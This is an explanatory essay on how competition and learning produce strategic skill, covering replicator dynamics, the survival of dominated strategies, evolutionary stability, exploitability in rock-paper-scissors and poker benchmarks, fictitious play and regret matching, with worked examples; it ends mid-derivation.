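# How competition selects for strategic skill in learning agents

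## What do selection, learning and strategic competence mean?

Competition can produce strategic skill in agents that nobody taught to play. Animals inherit ways of fighting over food, and those whose ways work leave more offspring. Traders who judge prices well grow richer and hold more of the market. Engineers who train a program to play poker keep the versions that win. In all these settings, an agent's gain depends on what the others do, so successful behaviour looks strategic even when no agent plans. Biologists have used evolutionary game theory to study this process in animal populations since the 1970s. Economists have argued about it since around 1950, when Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman proposed that the firms that survive in a market are those that act as if they maximised profit. Computer scientists now use competition deliberately to build agents.

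Competition can produce skill, but competing populations can also cycle through the same strategies, gradually begin to collude, or produce champions with a weakness that a novice could find. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms, mostly from game theory.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are numbers that usually represent preferences or money. In biology, they may instead represent expected offspring, with versions of a gene as the strategies (Nachbar, 2023, *Game Theory Basics I*). The same mathematics therefore applies whether players choose their strategies or inherit them.

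In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does better against every choice the other players could make. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. If the 0 in the table were a 1, cooperation would be only weakly dominated, because both strategies would earn 1 against a defector.

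A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. A Nash equilibrium can include a weakly dominated strategy but never a strictly dominated one. In the altered table, for example, one player cooperating while the other defects is an equilibrium, since the cooperator would gain nothing by switching.

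In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and a strategy is a rule that can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round and has a higher total from the third round on. Repetition therefore changes which strategies are good, even though the payoffs in each round stay the same.

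Rock-paper-scissors is a different kind of game. Again the payoffs belong to the player who picks the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. It is also intransitive, since paper beats rock and scissors beat paper but rock beats scissors, so the moves can't be ranked from best to worst. A pure strategy always plays the same move, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. Nachbar gives the example of an opponent who plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. Against this opponent, rock earns an average of 0 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/6 per round. Scissors also earn 1/6 and paper loses 1/3, so rock, scissors and any mixture of the two are best responses.

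The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Every move earns 0 on average against that mixture, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and here the value is 0.

In 1950, John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, choosing at random with set probabilities. As Nachbar recounts, Nash's thesis also interprets these probabilities as shares of a population. In rock-paper-scissors, a third of the players would always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, with nobody randomising. An account of selection needs this interpretation because selection acts on how common each strategy is.

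### Selection and learning

The standard statement of what selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect their rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (heredity). In a 1985 restatement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions both necessary and sufficient. Philosophers of biology are still working on the exact wording. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) offers two new formulations, each for a different use of such a summary.

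The conditions for selection require neither genes nor struggle. Lewontin observed that heredity can be cultural, and that two strains of bacteria undergo selection even in a surplus of nutrients if one divides faster. Selection can also act on nonliving things. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added an inhibitor, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1, so the mutant took over. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage. Fitness, the measure of success that determines how fast a type spreads, therefore depends on the type's environment, and in a game much of that environment consists of the other players.

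Selection changes a population without changing any of its members. A player that always plays rock keeps playing rock until it disappears. In the standard model, the replicator dynamic, each strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. A learner, by contrast, changes its own behaviour in response to experience, such as by trying scissors after losing to paper a few times.

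Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, combine selection and learning in one model. Each generation faces one of two states of the world, and each individual picks one of two actions. Individuals whose action suits the state each leave *m* offspring, and the rest leave none. If behaviour is fixed at birth and the right behaviour starts out rare, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt to a changed environment. With learning that parents pass on to their offspring, the time to adapt no longer depends on how rare the right behaviour was at the start. If learning works well enough, adaptation is faster still when agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

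The same model shows that fitness can differ from average payoff, so selection does not always favor the policy with the highest average payoff. Suppose the first state occurs 70% of the time. An individual who always bets on it expects 0.7*m* offspring, more than under any other policy, but a lineage made up of such individuals dies out the first time the other state occurs. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 70% of members bet on the first state and 30% on the other, although they average only 0.58*m* offspring each. The model cannot show how strategic skill arises, because its individuals do not play against each other.

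Selection also differs in who, if anyone, sets the criterion. A breeder decides what counts as success and which animals reproduce, whereas nobody decides this in nature. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this distinction to AI in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control fitness criteria and reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

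Most competitive training so far is breeding. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write programs that play repeated rock-paper-scissors. In one version of their method, an evolutionary search system called AlphaEvolve repeatedly sampled earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and had the model modify them. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it counts as breeding because the researchers wrote the score. A designer's score can be wrong, and in Lo and Zhao's model, more search under an evaluation with the wrong target only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

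### Four senses of strategic competence

Strategic competence is the ability to choose well when the result depends on what others choose. Choosing well can mean at least four things: avoiding dominated strategies, being hard to exploit, earning high payoffs against the opponents actually present, or modelling opponents well enough to handle new opponents and new games.

Avoiding dominated strategies is the least demanding standard of strategic competence. It requires no knowledge of the opponent, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it leaves defection as the only choice. In rock-paper-scissors no move is dominated, so even a player who always plays rock meets the standard.

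Being hard to exploit has an exact measure in two-player zero-sum games. The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff, which *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) writes for the first player as

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v^* - \min_j \,(x^{\top}A)_j$$

Here $x$ lists the probabilities with which the player chooses each move, $A$ is the payoff table, $j$ runs over the opponent's moves and $v^*$ is the value of the game. "Always rock" earns 0 against rock, −1 against paper and 1 against scissors. Its worst case is −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the most that anyone can lose in a round. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each does worst against paper, losing 1/4 on average, and so has an exploitability of 1/4. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. (Researchers often report NashConv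 instead, the sum of the exploitabilities of both players' strategies.)

Exploitability is hard to apply outside two-player zero-sum games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition covers only those games, although extensions to more players exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player's loss need not be the other's gain, so the harm an opponent could do is a poor guide to what a self-interested opponent will do.

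A strategy that is hard to exploit may still earn little against the opponents actually present, because its earnings depend on who they are. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the equal mixture wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average of 0. No opponent can beat this mixture on average. "Always paper" wins every round against the rock player, but it is fully exploitable, because an opponent who switches to scissors beats it every round.

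A player who partly exploits an opponent also becomes partly exploitable. Suppose a player chooses paper outright with probability $e$ and otherwise uses the equal mixture. The player gains an average of $e$ per round against an opponent who always plays rock and loses an average of $e$ per round against one who always plays scissors, so expected profit against rock and exploitability rise by the same amount. The equal mixture is the only strategy with zero exploitability, and its expected profit is zero against every opponent.

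*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both qualities in 1,000-round matches against 43 programs. Most of the programs came from tournaments held in the early 2000s, and some were deliberately weak.

| Player | Average result per match | Largest average loss to any of the 43 |
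|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 9 |
| Language model (Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters) | 201 | 46 |
| Greenberg (winner of the second tournament) | 288 | 4 |

The equal mixture's loss of 9 points is noise. Greenberg scores highly and loses almost nothing, but its figure of 4 counts only the harm that these 43 programs could do. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the average loss across the population rose from 316 to 420. Repeating the game does not remove the conflict in principle either. An opponent designed with knowledge of Greenberg's code could randomise until the first round in which Greenberg favoured some move, exploit that preference, and randomise from then on. Greenberg was safe because none of its opponents in this population had been designed with that knowledge.

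In poker too, adapting to an opponent helps when the opponent plays badly enough. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained an agent to adapt to its opponent in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards. Against an extremely aggressive opponent, the agent won 0.84 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand, while equilibrium play won 0.02. Across twelve opponents, it averaged 0.11 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play, but it did worse than equilibrium play against four of them. Against one that called slightly too often, it lost 0.17 per hand, while equilibrium play roughly broke even.

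A learner can try both to exploit its opponent and to guarantee itself a minimum payoff. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask that an algorithm approach the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents, never fall much below the guaranteed payoff against anyone else, and do well against a copy of itself. Their algorithm spends some rounds working out what sort of opponent it faces, then exploits it, and switches to the safe strategy whenever its average payoff drops too low. A wrong guess about the opponent therefore leads to a limited number of bad rounds. Research on "safe exploitation", which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) traces back to a 2004 paper by McCracken and Bowling, sets explicit limits on the losses from such wrong guesses.

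All of this depends on modelling opponents. Iocaine Powder, which won the first of the rock-paper-scissors tournaments, keeps several predictions of the opponent's next move. From each prediction it derives further strategies in case the opponent has anticipated its reply, and it plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Such modelling transfers only partly to unfamiliar opponents. A neural network that Lanctot and colleagues trained on games among 30 of the programs predicted moves in those games with 69% accuracy. In games among programs it had never seen, its accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the one in three expected from guessing.

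Coping with new games requires still more of an agent. Powers and Shoham tested their algorithm across a large suite of games, and it earned more than its rivals did against every opponent except itself. But it received each game's payoff table in advance, and its designers had already worked out how it should use one.

Keeping whatever wins selects most directly for strategies that score well against the current opponents, and different opponents may reward very different strategies. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments of Hennes and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's programs competed against an equilibrium mixture of earlier programs, in which weak players carried little weight. The resulting strategy earned only 50 points per match against the 43 tournament programs. A simpler procedure, which asked the language model to revise a program only while it was losing, earned 160. AlphaEvolve's worst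 loss was smaller, at 25 points compared with 38, but results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance. Hennes and colleagues attribute the pattern to the opponents, since programs that rarely face weak players gain little by learning to beat them.

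## Does selection remove bad strategies from a population?

In the simplest model of selection, strictly dominated strategies provably die out. Their players always earn less than they would with some other strategy, so they leave fewer copies until none remain. But this result fails after fairly small changes to how strategies spread, and even where it holds, the population can end up with much lower payoffs than it had at the start.

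### The replicator dynamic

Take a very large population in which players meet at random. Suppose the number of players using strategy $i$ grows at a rate equal to the strategy's average payoff, $F_i$. The whole population then grows at the overall average payoff, $\bar F$, which gives the replicator dynamic for the share $x_i$ of strategy $i$:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(F_i - \bar F)$$

Taylor and Jonker introduced this equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983, according to the *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025).

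The replicator dynamic can also describe players who imitate each other, without any births or deaths. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list three imitation rules that lead to it. Under one of them, a player meets a random member of the population and, if that member's strategy earns more, adopts it with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow of players from strategy $j$ to strategy $i$ is then $x_i x_j (F_i - F_j)$, and summing over every $j$ gives the replicator dynamic.

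To see what happens to a dominated strategy, compare two shares through the logarithm of their ratio. The average payoff cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = F_i - F_j$$

If $i$ strictly dominates $j$, the right-hand side is positive in every state of the population, and in a finite game it never drops below some fixed $\delta > 0$. So the logarithm rises without limit, and because $x_i$ cannot exceed 1, $x_j$ shrinks towards zero at least as fast as $e^{-\delta t}$. This requires only that both strategies are present at the start. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, credit this result to a 1980 paper by Akin.

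In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, let $x$ be the share of cooperators. Cooperators earn $3x$ on average and defectors earn $5x + (1-x) = 1 + 4x$, so defection's advantage is $1 + x$, which is always at least 1. Start with 99 cooperators for every defector. The logarithm of the odds is then about 4.6, and it falls by at least 1 per unit of time, so by time 9.2 at the latest it has reached −4.6, which means 99 defectors for every cooperator. (The exact time is about 6.6, because the advantage is close to 2 while most players still cooperate.)

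Meanwhile, the average payoff, $1 + 3x - x^2$, drops from 2.99 to 1.03. Defectors out-earned cooperators throughout, but the defectors at the end earn about a third of what the cooperators earned at the beginning. The replicator dynamic depends only on differences in payoff within the population at a given time, so a loss that everyone shares does not slow the removal of a dominated strategy.

The elimination also proceeds in rounds. Once a dominated strategy has nearly vanished, another strategy that was useful only against it may be dominated in the remaining game, and *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* notes that such strategies die out too. A population can therefore reach the same result as players who reason that "nobody will play A, so there is no point in playing B", even though none of its members reasons.

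### Evolutionary stability

A population of only cooperators does not change under the replicator dynamic, since there is no defector to copy. But if a single defector appears, defection starts to spread. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price gave biologists a definition that separates states like all-cooperation from states that can withstand newcomers, in a paper on why animals in conflict often avoid injuring each other.

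Write $E(S,T)$ for the payoff of strategy $S$ against strategy $T$. A strategy $S$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $T$, one of two conditions holds:

- $E(S,S) > E(T,S)$, so that rare newcomers do worse against the residents than the residents do, or
- $E(S,S) = E(T,S)$ and $E(S,T) > E(T,T)$, so that newcomers do equally well against residents but worse when they meet each other.

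Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition. The second matters for mixtures, as in the hawk-dove game, where two animals contest food worth 2. A hawk fights and a dove retreats from hawks. Two doves share the food, while two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 4, and the other takes the food. A hawk therefore earns −1 on average against another hawk and 2 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove. Hawks do better than doves when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the two types earn the same only when each makes up half the population. Playing hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable. It earns −1/2 against a pure hawk, where another pure hawk would earn −1, and 3/2 against a pure dove, where another pure dove would earn 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the stable outcome leaves everyone worse off than they could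 be, since each animal averages 1/2 but would get 1 in a population of doves.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a Nash equilibrium strategy, because no other strategy does better against it than it does against itself. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) summarises a similar but looser connection between the replicator dynamic and equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the dynamic. If every deviation from the equilibrium would lower the deviator's payoff, populations that start nearby converge to it. If a population that starts with every strategy present converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, because any strategy with an above-average payoff would still be growing.

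None of this guarantees that a population converges, or that the equilibrium it reaches contains only good strategies.

### Weak dominance and endless cycles

The log-ratio argument works only if the payoff difference stays above some fixed positive amount. Under weak dominance, the difference can shrink toward zero. For example, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with three strategies (always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat), tit-for-tat weakly dominates always cooperate. Both earn 30 against cooperative partners, but against a defector tit-for-tat earns 9 and always cooperate earns 0.

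Suppose that 60% of a population starts with tit-for-tat, 20% with unconditional cooperation and 20% with defection. Defectors earn less than tit-for-tat players and die out quickly. Cooperating unconditionally is a disadvantage only while defectors remain, so selection stops acting against it once they are gone. Solving the equations for this case shows that unconditional cooperators still make up just under 20% of the population at the end, though they would do badly if defectors came back.

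Rock-paper-scissors populations fail in a different way, by never settling. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average payoff is always 0 and the payoffs of the three moves add up to 0. The growth rates of the three shares therefore also add up to 0, which keeps the product of the shares constant. This product is largest when each share is a third, so a population that starts anywhere else can't reach that point. If half the players start with rock and a quarter with each other move, the population cycles forever through mixtures that are all exploitable, with each move's share varying between about 19% and 50%.

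The size of the stakes decides what the circles look like. If winning gains more than losing costs, the product grows and the population spirals in to the equal mixture. If losing costs more, the swings widen until almost everyone plays rock, then almost everyone plays paper, and so on. For two-player zero-sum games in general, *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes a pattern in two stages: the dynamic removes dominated strategies, one round after another, and then orbits among those that are left. (The same equation describes some learners that keep their regret low, so the cycles are not peculiar to populations.)

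### When growth is not proportional to payoff

In the replicator dynamic, doubling a strategy's payoff advantage doubles its growth advantage. But offspring may not increase in proportion to food, territory or money. A more general model lets strategy $i$ grow at a rate $f(F_i)$, where $F_i$ is its payoff and $f$ is any increasing function. The same argument works if one pure strategy dominates another, because the strategy with the higher payoff still grows faster.

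Selection is less reliable at removing a strategy that is dominated only by a mixture of others. Suppose the environment alternates between two states. Strategy A earns 9 in the first and 1 in the second, strategy B earns 1 and then 9, and strategy M earns 4.9 in both. Neither A nor B dominates M, but an even mixture of them earns 5 in each state and so strictly dominates it. If a strategy's growth rate is the square root of its payoff, A and B each grow at an average rate of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, while M grows at about 2.2. M therefore takes over despite being dominated, because its payoff is steady.

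In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) proved that selection eliminates all strictly dominated strategies if it satisfies a condition they call convex monotonicity. Under this condition, whenever a mixed strategy earns more than a pure one, the average growth rate of the strategies in the mixture is also higher. If growth depends only on payoff, through a function $f$, then $f$ must be increasing and convex, so that each extra unit of payoff adds at least as much growth as the one before. The replicator dynamic is a borderline case because its $f$ is a straight line. Hofbauer and Weibull also proved that if growth depends only on payoff and the condition fails, there are games in which a dominated strategy survives from many starting points.

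Viossat (2011) explains in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* that their counterexample adds to rock-paper-scissors a fourth strategy, which is dominated by the equal mixture of the other three. The population's cycling then produces the fluctuations from which the fourth strategy benefits by being steady, so the environment does not have to alternate.

Separate generations have the same effect even when $f$ is a straight line. If each generation's numbers are multiplied by payoff, A grows by a factor of 9 and then 1, a geometric mean of 3 per generation, while M grows by a factor of 4.9 every generation. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage that always bets on the likelier state dies out for the same reason. The effect weakens when the game accounts for only a small part of reproduction. If a background fitness of 100 is added to every payoff, A's geometric mean is about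 104.92 per generation and M's is 104.9, so M slowly disappears.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues depart much further from the standard assumption. In their model, an agent plans by scoring each strategy on how well it accounts for the opponent's behaviour, as a statistician scores hypotheses. The equation therefore uses the logarithm of the opponent's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, which reverses every dominance relation. Cooperation takes over in the prisoner's dilemma, but defection takes over in games where cooperation is the dominant strategy, so the change is not an improvement overall. Selection removes strategies that score badly on the measure that drives growth, and a strategy's payoff may be a poor guide to that score.

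### How dominated strategies survive

All of these models share a feature that is easy to overlook. A strategy spreads only from those who already play it, and a rare strategy gets neither help nor hindrance from being rare. Hofbauer and Sandholm asked what happens if players sometimes try strategies directly, without copying anyone. They considered every dynamic that meets four requirements:

- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in the population's movement.
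- Positive correlation: whenever the population is moving, strategies that earn more tend to grow more.
- Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- Innovation: if an unused strategy is a best response and the population is not at equilibrium, some players take it up.

The replicator dynamic violates the last two of the four requirements, since a strategy that nobody plays stays absent forever. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that for any dynamic that meets all four, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points, even though the requirements seem to describe players who are somewhat more sensible than mere copiers.

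Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof builds the game in three steps. They begin with a game of three strategies, which they call the hypnodisk game, whose payoffs keep the population moving. Near the equal mixture of the three, common strategies earn more, which drives the population away from that mixture, while far from it rare strategies earn more, which drives the population back. In between, the payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other, and the population ends up circling in a ring.

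Next they add a fourth strategy, an exact twin of the third. On every lap, the population passes through states in which the third strategy is a best response. The twin is then a best response too, so by innovation it gains players even if it had none. Finally, they subtract a small amount from the twin's payoff, so that the third strategy strictly dominates this "feeble twin". But by continuity, a small enough penalty barely alters the population's path, so the twin keeps a share of the players.

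The proof does not show how large the penalty can be, so Hofbauer and Sandholm computed examples. They used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, and added a "feeble twin", a copy of scissors with the penalty subtracted from its payoff. For each population share, the table gives the largest penalty at which the twin still repeatedly reaches that share.

| How players judge a strategy they might switch to | 10% of players | 5% | 1% |
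|---|---|---|---|
| Against the population's average payoff | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Against their own current payoff | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

A penalty of 0.66 is large in a game where a win is worth 1. The twin does better in the second row because players doing badly with rock or paper will switch to almost any strategy that scores higher, including the twin, even when scissors would score higher still.

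Pure copying is a special case, and Hofbauer and Sandholm describe the elimination results as "knife-edge cases". Under the replicator dynamic, the shares of two identical strategies stay in a constant ratio, so even a tiny payoff penalty on one is enough to eliminate it. When Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90% replicator dynamic with 10% direct comparison, the shares of identical strategies evened out and a slightly worse copy could survive.

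Mertikopoulos and Viossat then showed that elimination can also fail under pure imitation. In the standard models, a player considers copying one randomly chosen member of the population. A player who meets someone with the same strategy might instead try again, since there is little to learn from them. Players of common strategies then sample more people and switch more often, which favours rare strategies. Other imitation rules favour common strategies, such as asking several people and considering whatever most of them do.

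Selection can fail to remove a dominated strategy even when there are only two strategies. Suppose players try at most twice to meet someone using the other strategy, and then switch with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. A dominated strategy that always earns 80% as much as its rival ends up with a third of the population, and it dies out only if it earns half as much or less. If imitation favours common strategies and the payoff difference is small enough, a dominated strategy that starts with a clear majority takes over the whole population.

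These players never compare the other person's payoff with their own, so they sometimes switch to a worse strategy. When Mertikopoulos and Viossat had players switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, a dominated strategy could no longer survive in a game with two strategies. It could still survive in games with four, where the population keeps cycling. In some games, its share of the population stays close to a half if imitation favours rare strategies, or close to one if imitation favours common ones.

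So selection eliminates the dominated strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that players compare payoffs before they switch. The results showing that dominated strategies can survive among such players rely on populations that never settle, because even crude rules find the better strategy once payoffs stop changing. Hofbauer and Sandholm concede that players who notice that a strategy is dominated should avoid it, but they argue that players in a large game with many participants may not know enough to notice.

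### Chance and small populations

The analysis so far leaves out chance, which can enter through payoffs when good or bad luck affects everyone who plays a given strategy at once. Because growth compounds, these shocks lower a strategy's long-run growth by half their variance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a result by Imhof for the prisoner's dilemma. Applied to the payoffs above, it implies that cooperation is certain to take over in the long run if the variance of defection's shocks exceeds that of cooperation's by more than 4.

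Chance also affects which strategies survive in a small population, because reproduction is partly luck. In the standard model, the Moran process, one member is copied at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. If all members of a population of 100 have the same fitness, each member's descendants have a 1% chance of eventually making up the whole population.

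Now let the members play the prisoner's dilemma, with fitness equal to $1 - w + w \times \text{payoff}$, where $w$ sets how much the game matters for reproduction. If $w$ is 0.001, a single cooperator among 99 defectors has about a 0.93% chance of taking over, and a single defector among 99 cooperators has about 1.09%. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, and yet its prospects are barely better than those of a coin toss between equals. If $w$ is 0.1, the cooperator's chance falls below one in a million. What counts is roughly the fitness difference multiplied by the size of the population, so a disadvantage that is fatal among a million players may go unpunished among a hundred. (Small populations also reward spite, since harming a rival improves one's own relative standing.)

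When strategies earn equal payoffs, their shares change only by chance. In the population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 30, so the two shares drift at random. Once drift brings unconditional cooperators above 44%, a single defector earns more than 30 and begins to spread. In rock-paper-scissors, chance moves the population from one circle to another until it is so far from the center that one of the moves disappears. If rock disappears first, scissors usually takes over the whole population because it beats paper. The first mutant that plays rock then wins every round.

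## Do agents that learn from experience reach equilibrium?

A player who faces the same game many times can learn from the results without waiting for selection. In two-player zero-sum games, simple learning rules bring the average of all past play toward equilibrium, though current play may never settle. In other games simple rules guarantee less, and several theorems show that whole classes of rules can fail to reach equilibrium.

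### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, dates from around 1950. Each player tracks how often the opponent has made each move and plays a best response to those frequencies, as if the opponent drew every move from a fixed distribution. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show each side half the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose both use fictitious play, the matcher starts with heads and the mismatcher with tails, and a player who is indifferent repeats the last move. The mismatcher then plays tails for 3 rounds, heads for 10 and tails for 18. The runs keep getting longer, but slowly enough that the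 overall share of heads approaches one half, even though anyone who noticed the runs could win almost every round.

An opponent who knows the rule can even win every round. The learner then loses 1 per round, although at least one of "always heads" and "always tails" would have broken even or better against the same moves.

### Regret matching

The gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing one fixed action is called regret. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a rule, regret matching, that drives average regret to zero whatever the opponents do. After $t$ rounds, the average regret for action $k$ is

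$$D_t(k) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[u(k, s_\tau^{-}) - u(s_\tau)\right]$$

Here $u(s_\tau)$ is the payoff the learner received in round $\tau$, and $u(k, s_\tau^{-})$ is what action $k$ would have earned against the moves the others made in that round. In the next round, the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero:

$$p_{t+1}(k) = \frac{\max(D_t(k),0)}{\sum_{j}\max(D_t(j),0)}$$

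If no action has positive regret, the player can choose any action. Total regrets give the same probabilities as average ones and are easier to follow by hand. Suppose the matcher starts with heads, and the opponent plays tails twice and then heads twice.

| Round | Matcher | Opponent | Matcher's payoff | Total regret, heads | Total regret, tails | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
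| 1 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

In round 1 the matcher lost 1 and would have won 1 with tails, so the regret for tails is 2. Tails stays the only action with positive regret until the end of round 4. By then the matcher has lost 2, while playing either heads or tails every round would have broken even, so both regrets are 2 and the matcher chooses its next move with equal probability.

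The proof that regret vanishes is short. Let $R_k$ be the positive part of the total regret for action $k$, and let $u_k$ be what $k$ will earn in the next round. The learner's expected payoff is the average of the $u_k$ weighted by the $R_k$, which I can write as $\bar u$, so

$$\sum_k R_k\,(u_k - \bar u) = 0$$

So the expected changes in regret neither add to nor subtract from the regret already built up. The sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows by at most a fixed amount per round, so total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{t}$ and average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues give the bound on average regret as the range of payoffs times $\sqrt{m/t}$, where $m$ is the number of actions. For matching pennies, this bound puts expected average regret at no more than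 0.01 after 80,000 rounds. No rule can guarantee a faster rate in general, because luck alone causes errors of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ even against an opponent who randomises with fixed probabilities.

### What low regret guarantees

If every player's average regret approaches zero, the frequencies of their combinations of moves approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of moves from which no player would gain, on average, by committing to one fixed move while the others kept to the distribution. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other distributions.

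Some of these patterns are better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium. In the hawk-dove game described earlier, two animals that take turns playing hawk against dove earn 2 and 0 alternately, an average of 1 each, compared with 1/2 each in the mixed equilibrium. Neither animal has any regret, because always playing hawk or always playing dove against the other's moves would have averaged only 1/2.

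In other patterns, players use strictly dominated strategies. Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors game with a "feeble twin" of scissors, and let a win score 1 and a loss −2. Suppose both players always make the same move, choosing rock, paper and the twin a third of the time each. They always tie, so each loses a third of the twin's penalty on average. A player who switched to any fixed action while the other's moves stayed the same would average −1/3 or worse, so neither has positive regret if the penalty is at most 1.

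Regret matching itself does not get stuck in this pattern. The gap between the total regret for scissors and the total regret for the twin grows by the full penalty every round, while no total regret can grow faster than $\sqrt{t}$. The twin's regret therefore becomes negative, and the learner stops playing it, except in rounds where no regret is positive and the rule leaves the choice open.

Hart and Mas-Colell also offer a version with a stronger guarantee. A player who last chose action $j$ calculates how much more it would have earned by playing $k$ every time it played $j$. It switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise repeats $j$. If everyone follows this procedure, joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs. No correlated equilibrium includes the twin,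 because replacing it with scissors always helps.

In two-player zero-sum games, low regret is enough for Nash equilibrium. Let $A$ be the first player's payoff table, $u$ the first player's average payoff, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the two players' strategies averaged over all rounds. If each player's average regret is at most $e$, then for all strategies $x$ and $y$

$$x^{\top}A\bar y \le u + e \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar x^{\top}A y \ge u - e$$

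The left inequality holds because a fixed strategy earns the same against a sequence of opposing strategies as against their average. Setting $y = \bar y$ on the right gives $\bar x^{\top}A\bar y \ge u - e$, and combining this with the left inequality gives

$$x^{\top}A\bar y \le \bar x^{\top}A\bar y + 2e$$

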